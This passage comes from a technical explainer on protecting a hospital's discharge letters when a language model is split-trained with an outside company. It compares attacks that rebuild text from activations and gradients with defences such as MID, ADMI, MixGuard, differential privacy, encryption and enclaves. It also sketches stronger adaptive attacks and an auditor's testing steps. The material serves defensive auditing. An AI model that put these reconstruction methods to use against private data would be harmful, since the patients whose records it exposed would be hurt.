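Any attacker whose guesses are right on average has a mean squared error of at least 1/F̄, where F̄ is the average of the diagonal entries of F. For example, if the head triples a pixel and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, F̄ is 9/0.36 = 25. The mean squared error is then at least 0.04, a typical error of 20% of the range from black to white.

The hospital can use its own head and records to compute this for each possible cut, without choosing an attack. To compare cuts fairly, it needs to use noise that reduces accuracy by the same amount at each one, because a layer that only doubles the values passing through it quadruples F̄ if the noise stays the same.

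The limit is weaker than it looks because it applies only to guesses that are right on average. It therefore doesn't cover the attackers who matter most, those who know what a typical record looks like. If pixel values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, an attacker who combines that knowledge with the noisy output has a mean squared error of 1/(25 + 16), or a typical error of about 16%. If the hospital sends the same scan five times with fresh noise, F̄ rises to 125 and the limit itself falls to 9%.

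An attacker recovering text only has to identify each token, which doesn't require a precise estimate of its embedding. If the estimate is off by 0.2 and the nearest alternative is 1.0 away, the attacker can still identify the word. Without noise, F̄ is also infinite for any head whose output depends on the input, so it can't show that a cut without added noise is safe.

### Noise, missing numbers and replaced words

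Noise hides a token poorly because the evidence for the token is spread across thousands of numbers. Suppose the activations for two candidate tokens differ by 0.1 in each of 4,096 numbers, and the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number. The noise in each number is ten times the difference, but the two activations are 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 apart, and the noise along the line between them still has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who picks the candidate nearer to the noisy activation is wrong about once in 1,500 attempts.

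Jin and colleagues describe another difficulty with adding noise. The company can read text by running its own output through a copy of the tail, which is the predictor that training is meant to improve, so noise that stops the copy from working also stops the hospital's tail from learning. In their tests on banking requests, noise lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 70.9% to 52.5%, below the 54.3% it reached without any fine-tuning. BiSR still scored 0.968, where 1 means it recovered every word. However, the server in their tests had the current weights of the head and tail, which the company would not have.

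Sparsification sets the numbers closest to zero to exactly zero. Even if it zeroes 90% of a token's 4,096 numbers, about 410 remain, and Qin and colleagues recovered much of the text from 128. Sparsification therefore has to zero nearly all the numbers before it hides much of the text.

The hospital could instead replace words before the text enters the head. SanText swaps some of the words for others with similar embeddings, and CusText can swap any word but chooses from a shorter list. In *VFLAIR-LLM*, these methods did better than noise at judging whether a film review was positive, but worse on tasks that involved writing answers, solving maths problems or producing code. Changing "superb" to "excellent" keeps a review positive, but changing one drug to another may make a discharge letter dangerous, and an assistant trained on such letters would learn the errors.

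### Penalties that train the head to hide its input

NoPeek adds a penalty to the training loss:

L + λ · dCor(e, h)

Here e is the text's embeddings, h is the activations that cross the cut, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance correlation, dCor, compares the distances between pairs of inputs with the distances between the corresponding pairs of activations. It is high if similar inputs produce similar activations and zero if the inputs and activations are unrelated.

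NoPeek performed badly on language models in tests by Jin and colleagues. On mental-health conversations, it lowered BiSR's score against Ministral 3 8B from 0.948 to 0.137, but the model's own score fell from 0.404 to 0.002. On the banking requests, Llama 3.1 8B lost all its accuracy, but BiSR still scored 0.974.

The mutual-information defence, MID, puts a small network called a bottleneck between the head and the cut. For each activation, the bottleneck produces a list of means μ and standard deviations s, draws random numbers from the bell curves they describe, and turns those into the activation that the hospital sends. Training adds the penalty

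½ Σ (μⱼ² + sⱼ² − log sⱼ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when every μ is 0 and every s is 1. The bottleneck then produces random noise from the same distribution for every text. A number with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) to the penalty. The average penalty is an upper limit on how much information the activations carry about the text, and therefore on how much any attacker can extract from them.

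That limit protects a letter only if it is very small. If each of 4,096 numbers contributes 0.01 bits, the total is 41 bits per token, well over the 15 needed to identify the token. The limit is also an average, so unusual letters may leak more. It doesn't cover the gradients that the tail sends back.

In *VFLAIR-LLM*, MID balanced privacy and accuracy best. On two BERT classification tasks with a private tail, all six MID settings ranked above every setting of noise, sparsification and adversarial training, which trains the head to defeat a simulated attacker.

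### Moving both ends away from the public weights

MID does not stop the company from using a public copy of the tail. *DualGuard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the private layers before joint training starts, then tries to keep them from drifting back. According to Gu and colleagues, it makes this change with a small layer in place of the company's body, then freezes the head for the main training. They argue that the small layer can harm the model's performance, and that the body can pull the tail back towards its old weights.

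ADMI, their alternative, has two stages.

1. In the warm-up, the hospital adds a small adapter that links the head's output to the tail's input. The company runs its real body but receives no gradients, because the adapter gives them a path back to the head within the hospital. A penalty pushes the tail away from the public version.
2. In the main training, gradients cross the cuts as usual. The hospital adds a bottleneck like MID's after the head and keeps the penalty on the tail.

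The tail's penalty is

1 / CE(public tail(z), private tail(z))

where CE is the cross-entropy between the two tails' predictions from the same input z. The penalty is large when the tails agree and shrinks as they diverge. To keep it from dominating training, ADMI caps its gradient at a tenth of the length of the main task's gradient.

During the warm-up, the head is still close to the public one, and its output reaches the company without passing through the bottleneck. The hospital should therefore use public text at this stage to avoid exposing its letters.

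Gu and colleagues compared seven defences on Llama 3 8B with questions about company filings. The task score measures how well the model's answers match the reference answers. The other columns give BLEU scores for the recovered text:

| Defence | Task score | PIDI, average | PIDI, prompts | PIDI, responses | Responses from the public tail alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
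| DP-Forward (noise) | 0.533 | 0.850 | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.844 |
| Sparsification | 0.527 | 0.649 | 0.550 | 0.748 | 0.808 |
| SanText (replaced words) | 0.431 | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| CusText (replaced words) | 0.498 | 0.849 | 0.864 | 0.833 | 0.754 |
| MID | 0.497 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.800 |
| DualGuard | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.032 | 0.860 | 0.839 |
| ADMI | 0.515 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.000 |

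The last column changes the ranking. By PIDI's average, MID is almost as good as ADMI. But under MID, a company can recover most of every answer without PIDI, by running its own output through the downloaded tail. PIDI's later corrections rely on the head's activations, which the bottleneck has altered, so they probably ruin a good first guess. The auditor should report whichever attack recovers the most, even if it is the simplest one.

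The same problem affects ADMI's weakest result, on general instructions with Qwen 2.5 7B. PIDI averaged 0.270 under ADMI, worse than the 0.139 under MID. The public tail alone recovered responses with a score of 0.757, compared with 0.807 without a defence, so ADMI barely protected the answers. Gu and colleagues used the same model successfully on the other two datasets, so a hospital can't assume that a setting that works for one task will work for another.

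On patient questions with Llama 3.2 3B, MID lowered PIDI's average score to 0.138, but the score for recovering sensitive details such as names was 0.250. Under ADMI, the sensitive-detail score was 0.057, below the 0.079 for random text.

ADMI increased total training time by 57% on Qwen and 27% on Llama 3 8B, and the finished models generated text 18% and 25% more slowly. The attacks tested against ADMI targeted prompts and answers after training, so the results don't show how well it protects the training letters against the full version of BiSR.

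### Disguises that the hospital removes itself

Noise damages the hospital's copy of an activation as much as the company's. Two defences from 2026 try to avoid this by altering the activations in a way that only the hospital can reverse.

MixGuard, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Art of Mixology*, mixes each private text's activations with those of other texts. Suppose one number is 4 for the private text and 10 for another text. The hospital could send two messages:

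- 1.5 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 13
- 0.5 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 9

Subtracting one from the other gives 4. If the body tripled everything, it would return 39 and 27, whose difference is 12, the correct output for the private text alone. The hospital also scrambles the messages with a second secret mixture, because otherwise the company could do the subtraction too.

The body of a real network isn't linear, so the unmixed result is approximate. A small calibration network trained on public text corrects it. MixGuard also inserts secret random tokens into the text and adds noise to the gradients.

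MixGuard lowered Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on school maths problems only from 46.9% to 45.5%. It reduced the score of a decoder like BiSR's from 0.760 to 0.042, and that of an attack on the gradients from 0.743 to 0.303. It also raised traffic from 8 to 40 megabytes per text in one test and tripled the computing time. The same fivefold increase in traffic would bring one pass over the hospital's letters to about 3.3 terabytes.

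PrivPair, from Jin and colleagues, uses two small networks that never leave the data holder. One alters the activations before they are sent out, and the other repairs what comes back. The hospital would keep the body frozen and train the two networks together on public text, rewarding the first for making the public tail's predictions wrong and the second for restoring the correct ones.

PrivPair kept the scores of three of the four attacks tested below 0.06 on every model and dataset. The fourth, BiSR, scored up to 0.273 on the mental-health conversations, compared with 0.996 without a defence. Llama 3.1 8B was 66.4% accurate on the banking requests with PrivPair, compared with 70.9% unprotected. The two networks increased the private layers' memory use by 5%, and total training time rose by about 40%.

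### An attacker who knows the defence

An attack can fail even when the activations still contain the whole text. If the hospital multiplied every activation by −1, a decoder trained on the public head would produce nonsense. A company that guessed the sign had been flipped could train another decoder on negated activations and recover the text. An unchanged attack may therefore score poorly only because the attacker hasn't adapted it yet.

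To handle noise with BiSR, the attacker trains several decoders, called experts, on activations from auxiliary text with different amounts of noise added, rather than one decoder on clean activations. The attacker next trains a gate that estimates how noisy an activation is and weights the experts accordingly, then trains the gate and experts together. This requires knowing roughly what kind of noise the hospital adds, but not the random numbers themselves.

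Jin and colleagues tested PrivPair against BiSR's decoder, which they trained on ordinary activations and did not retrain on disguised ones. They argue that a real attacker couldn't retrain it, because that would require known texts paired with their disguised activations, and the network that does the disguising stays private.

But their training procedure seems to supply such pairs. To train the two networks, the data holder sends the same public text through the server's body with and without the disguise, and repeats this in short bursts throughout training. A server that recovers the text from the plain version can then match it to the disguised version. Since the body's public weights don't change, the hospital could avoid this by training the two networks on a rented machine that it controls.

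Chen and colleagues tested MixGuard against attackers who know how it works. One attacker learned from the public text that the client sends while training the calibration network. Another made up its own secret mixtures and trained a decoder to undo them, with twice as much training. No score exceeded 0.30. However, these attackers used only the activations, and gradients had leaked more in the main tests.

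MixGuard chooses its mixtures so that some combination of the messages equals the private activation exactly, which a stronger attack could exploit. With three messages, as in some of the tests, the secret is three numbers that stay the same for every token in the text. A company with a close copy of the head could run candidate tokens through it and keep those whose activations are a combination of the three messages, much as *DAGER* does with gradients. The secret tokens wouldn't prevent this, because the company would recover them along with the letter. Chen and colleagues don't report testing such an attack.

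To test a defence properly, the hospital's auditor can take these steps before any letters cross the cut:

1. Give the attacker the defence's code, its settings and the public weights, but not its random numbers or private weights.
2. Let the attacker build its own copies of the defence with different random numbers, pass auxiliary text through them and train a decoder on the results.
3. Repeat this with pairs of known text and real disguised activations, as an insider with a user account might collect.
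4. Add the gradients, since a decoder's rough guess may be enough for BiSR's corrections to work.
5. Measure the model's accuracy at the same setting, and count recovered names, doses and diagnoses separately from other words.

The auditor should also run the retrained attack on the undefended model, because if it fails there too, its failure against the defence isn't evidence that the defence works. In the MixGuard tests, BiSR scored only 0.424 on the maths problems without a defence, well below the simple decoder's 0.760, so its low score under MixGuard is weak evidence that MixGuard protects the data.

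## Differential privacy, encryption and protected hardware

Tests of defences such as ADMI and MixGuard show only that particular attacks failed. Differential privacy offers a proof that covers every attack, including those not yet invented. Encryption and protected hardware stop the server from reading the data it processes. These methods protect against different observers, so a hospital that picks the wrong one may get no protection from the company it is worried about.

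### The definition, and the limit on membership tests

Suppose M is a training procedure that involves some randomness, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε, training is almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without the record. The δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping δ below one divided by the number of records, which is 0.00005 for 20,000 letters.

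The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let S be all the models for which a test would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the test's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The table ignores δ. The third column shows the largest possible gap between the two rates, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), a formula from *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022). The last two columns show how sure an attacker can become that a record was in the training data, using a formula from *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025).

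| ε | Most members a test can find at 0.1% false positives | Largest possible advantage | Greatest certainty, starting from 50% | Greatest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.76 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.96 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 0.999 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the inequality allows a true positive rate of 298%, which rules out nothing.

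A stated ε is only an upper limit on the leak, and its value depends on how carefully someone calculated it. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) analysed one training run with several methods. For the same noise, the crudest method gave an ε of 8,421 and the best gave 10. A simple loss test on that model identified 7.8% of the training examples at a 5% false positive rate, which is little better than chance.

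An auditor can also use the inequality in reverse, to calculate a minimum ε from a test's results. If a test identifies 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as LiRA did on CIFAR-10, ε must be at least ln 84, or about 4.4, ignoring sampling error. A supplier who claimed ε = 1 for such a model would be wrong.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a network with this guarantee. Abadi and colleagues introduced its present form, in which each training step has five parts.

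1. Pick a random batch, including each record independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Update the weights with the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running account.

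With clipping, one record can shift the total by at most C. When σ = 4, C is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, so a single step reveals little about any record. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001 give ε ≈ 1.26 after 10,000 steps. With these settings, the hospital would use batches of about 200 letters and make 100 passes over the data.

The same guarantee covers anything computed later from the finished weights without going back to the letters. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. Because of it, no one can get around the limit by prompting the model, copying it or patching in layers.

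The auditor should check how the software picks its batches. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most software shuffles the records into fixed batches but reports an ε calculated for independent random picks, and shuffling can give weaker protection than random picks. They also prove that very low noise rules out strong protection. By their formula, for one pass of 100 shuffled batches, either the noise level σ is at least 0.33 or a worst-case attacker can reach an advantage of at least 0.43. That attacker sees every noisy update, which a user of the finished assistant doesn't.

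### Limits on recovering a record

Differential privacy also limits reconstruction, by an amount that depends on what the attacker could have guessed anyway. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), the study of an attacker who knows every record but one, proves that with δ = 0,

chance of recovery with the model ≤ e^ε × chance of recovery without it

Suppose a patient has one of 300 equally likely diagnoses. At ε = 1, an attacker with the model can name the right one at most 0.9% of the time. At ε = 4 the limit is 18%, and at ε = 8 there is no limit. But the attacker's chance of guessing a random nine-digit patient number stays below three in a million even at ε = 8. A large ε can therefore protect long, unpredictable details while leaving short, guessable ones exposed.

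*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) tested reconstruction attacks on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD. The attacker knew every training record except the target and saw every noisy gradient, yet began to recover CIFAR-10 images well only when ε was between 1,000 and 10,000. An attacker with only the finished model did far worse. The paper also found that training settings with the same ε could differ significantly in how often reconstruction succeeded, so ε alone doesn't fully describe the risk.

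### One letter or one patient

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, so what counts as a record matters as much as ε. If the hospital counts each letter as a record, the guarantee hides whether any one letter was in the training data. A patient with ten letters has much weaker protection. Removing the letters one at a time applies the factor e^ε ten times, so ε = 1 per letter becomes ε = 10 for this patient, and δ grows by a factor of about 13,000.

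The hospital can fix this by treating everything about one patient as a single record. It would pick patients rather than letters for each batch, and clip the combined gradient of each patient's letters. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting the whole person by default, according to a vendor's summary, Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*.

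### Noise that arrives after the server has seen the letter

Suppose the hospital and the company train the assistant with DP-SGD at ε = 1. Each party clips the gradients for its own layers and adds noise to them before updating its weights. Someone who later queries the assistant can learn very little about any one letter. But in every training step, the company receives the exact activations of every letter in the batch before either party adds that step's noise, so it could still run BiSR on them. The ε = 1 guarantee applies to the finished model and would hold even if the company had read all 20,000 letters.

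The company also generates the noise for the body's weights, so it knows what to subtract. A malicious company could leave the noise out.

Protection against the company has to start before the message leaves the hospital. The definition of differential privacy then applies to each letter separately, so the company must be almost equally likely to receive a given message whichever letter the hospital sent. Researchers call this local differential privacy.

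This takes far more noise. For a single message, a standard formula sets the noise's standard deviation at √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times the greatest possible distance between two messages. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the multiplier is 4.8. If the hospital scales each token's activation to a length of at most 1, the activations of two 1,000-token letters can be 63 apart. The noise added to each number then has a standard deviation of about 306. In an activation of length 1 with 4,096 numbers, a typical number is about 0.016, so the noise is roughly 20,000 times as large.

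DP-SGD needs less noise because it adds the noise to a total over many letters. Two hundred letters can together push the weights towards the hospital's template, while each one shifts the total only slightly. Activations are not added together in this way, so the noise has to hide each letter on its own. The calculation also covers only one message. The gradients the hospital sends need their own noise, and every further pass adds to ε unless the hospital freezes the head and resends the same noisy activations.

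Published defences for activations and text therefore tend to use a much larger ε or protect something smaller than a whole letter. A defence with ε = 1 per token has, by the simplest calculation, ε = 1,000 for a 1,000-token letter. SanText's limit depends on how far apart two words are, so a small ε makes similar words hard to tell apart but gives a much weaker guarantee for unrelated ones.

*Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) tests software that rewrites whole texts with ε between 250 and 1,500. An ε of 250 allows a leak of up to 361 bits. That may be too little to recover a long letter word for word, but it is several times what is needed for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. Even at an ε of 250, the larger rewriting model's coherence score on mental-health posts was 0.098, against a baseline of 0.393. A defence with such a high ε may still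 stop today's attacks, but only tests can show that. The noise defence DP-Forward did little against PIDI.

### What private training costs a language model

Google trained a language model with a billion weights entirely under differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee applies separately to each copy of a repeated sequence. The researchers ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples, and the model reproduced none of them, even approximately. Non-private Gemma models all reproduced some.

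The model is much weaker than comparable ones. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, from 2019. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences to make the noise small relative to the total. Each batch was 26 times the size of the hospital's whole collection, so the hospital would have to start from a public model and apply DP-SGD only to the fine-tuning.

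Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, did this with a dataset almost exactly the size of the hospital's. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, protecting each 512-token sequence. The model then wrote articles from their titles, and software checked what percentage of its claims the real articles supported:

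| Fine-tuning | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the improvement, and at ε = 8 the model did no better on AI topics than before fine-tuning. On the science articles, the private model often had better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, even though it got more facts wrong, so a hospital that checks only perplexity could miss the errors.

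In a smaller experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 trained without noise learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. With noise, it needed 60 appearances per pass at ε = 30, and at ε = 13 or below it didn't learn even the facts that appeared 60 times. An assistant trained with this noise would probably learn the layout of a discharge letter but little about a drug that appears in only a few. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the doctor's notes supply the facts of each case, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't test models that work from notes.

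*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A model fine-tuned without differential privacy had a membership advantage of 0.358, while all three private versions, including one with ε = 8, had 0.10 or less. The private versions were also better at predicting general text. However, the non-private model had almost completely memorised its training data, so it was easy to improve on. The test still shows that ε = 8 can stop a particular attack, even though its formal guarantee allows an advantage of up to 0.999.

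DP-SGD is also slower and uses more memory because it computes a separate gradient for every record. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that training only a small set of added weights reduces this extra time and memory.

### Computing on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, the hospital encrypts 5 and 3, the server adds them in encrypted form, and the hospital decrypts the result with a key only it has and gets 8. In a three-part split, the server would receive encrypted activations, run the body on them and return an encrypted output.

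The main obstacle is computation. Common schemes handle only addition and multiplication, so other operations need approximations. Each multiplication also adds errors, which eventually make the result unreadable.

Researchers have tried this with three-part splits that classify heart signals. Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, in *Split Ways*, used 13,245 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection, and Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Love or Hate?*, used 19,267 longer recordings from PTB-XL. Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023), in *Split Without a Leak*, then tested a revised protocol on both. Times and traffic are for one pass over the data:

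| Data | Protocol | Accuracy | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | Unencrypted | 88.1% | 8.6 seconds | 0.033 GB |
| MIT-BIH | *Split Ways* | 85.3% | 14 hours | 37,840 GB |
| MIT-BIH | *Split Without a Leak* | 83.5% | 2.3 hours | 240 GB |
| PTB-XL | Unencrypted | 67.7% | 15.6 seconds | 0.32 GB |
| PTB-XL | *Love or Hate?* | 65.4% | 20 hours | 115,640 GB |
| PTB-XL | *Split Without a Leak* | 58.7% | 28 hours | 2,625 GB |

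With a less demanding encryption setting, *Split Ways* reached 85.4% accuracy in about four hours, with 4,490 gigabytes of traffic. But in all these tests the server ran just one linear layer, which for MIT-BIH had about 1,300 weights. The 28 blocks in the hospital example have about 5.6 billion weights and include many operations that homomorphic encryption can only approximate.

Encrypting the activations wasn't enough to hide them, because the client in the original protocol also sent two unencrypted gradients, one for the server's output and one for its weights. As in federated learning, the server could combine the two to work out the activations, which were the input to its layer. Nguyen and colleagues did this and recovered patterns that closely resembled the original heartbeats. In their revised protocol, the client no longer sends the weight gradient.

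Their description suggests that two leaks remain. After each step, the client decrypts the server's updated weights and sends them back, so the server can subtract the old weights from the new ones to recover the weight gradient. The client also seems to send the output gradient unencrypted, which reveals the heartbeat's class because the tail has no weights of its own. An auditor should list every message the server can read and check what it could calculate by combining them.

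### Splitting the calculation between servers

Secure multiparty computation replaces the single server with two or more that must not share what they receive. The hospital could split an activation of 5 into 12 and −7 and send one part to each server. If a layer triples its input, the servers return 36 and −21, which add up to 15. Neither part alone reveals anything about the activation, because the hospital chose the split at random.

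The servers can easily add hidden numbers or multiply them by known weights, but they must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or perform most non-linear operations. Traffic is therefore the main bottleneck. PUMA (2023) describes a three-server system that took about five minutes to produce one token with Llama 7B. At that speed, a 300-token draft would take about a day, and training requires far more computation. The hospital would also have to trust that the servers' operators won't collude, which is hard to believe if one company runs them all.

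### Putting the whole model in protected hardware

Modern server processors and some GPUs can run an entire model in an enclave, whose memory the hardware encrypts and keeps the machine's operator from accessing. Before sending letters, the hospital checks an attestation, a signed report from the chip that identifies the software in the enclave. The hospital then sends the letters over an encrypted connection that ends in the enclave.

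Computing inside an enclave is far faster than computing on encrypted numbers. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 GPU, Jianwei Zhu and others found that protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, though they didn't measure training. Using an enclave also removes the privacy reason for dividing the network, since the hospital can put all 32 blocks and the letters in the same one.

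The hospital has to trust the chip's maker and design. Some attacks on enclaves infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. In 2025, several academic groups connected inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory, and some extracted the keys that sign attestations. An operator with those keys could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but a company that owns the building has physical access. The hospital would therefore be safer renting the hardware from a firm with no interest in the letters.

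### Choosing protection for each observer

Encryption, multiparty computation and enclaves hide the training computation, but the finished model's answers reveal as much about the training data as before. Apart from rounding and approximation, training produces the same weights, so the same membership tests and extraction prompts work. A hospital worried about both the company and later users needs differential privacy as well. It could run DP-SGD inside an enclave, where the company sees neither the activations nor the noise.

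The table assumes that the hospital counts all of a patient's letters as one record wherever it uses differential privacy, and that the holder of the body never saw the training messages.

| Measure | User of the finished model | Server during training | Later holder of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with a small ε | Limits membership inference and recovery | No protection | Same limits as for a user |
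| Enough noise on activations and gradients for a small ε | Protects only if the hospital also trains the head and tail privately | Limits what it can learn, at a severe cost in accuracy | Same limits as for the server |
| Trained disguises such as ADMI | No guarantee | Stopped most tested attacks, without proof | No guarantee |
| Body left at its public weights | No protection | No protection from reading activations | Nothing to find in the body |
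| Homomorphic encryption | No protection | Hides the letters if no readable message reveals them; too slow for a large language model | Protects only while the weights stay encrypted |
| Secure multiparty computation | No protection | Hides the letters unless the servers cooperate; very slow | One server's part reveals nothing; the combined weights have no protection |
| Whole-model enclave | No protection | Hides the letters unless the hardware fails | Protects only while the weights stay in the enclave |
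| DP-SGD inside an enclave | Limits membership inference and recovery | Hides the letters unless the hardware fails | Same limits as for a user |
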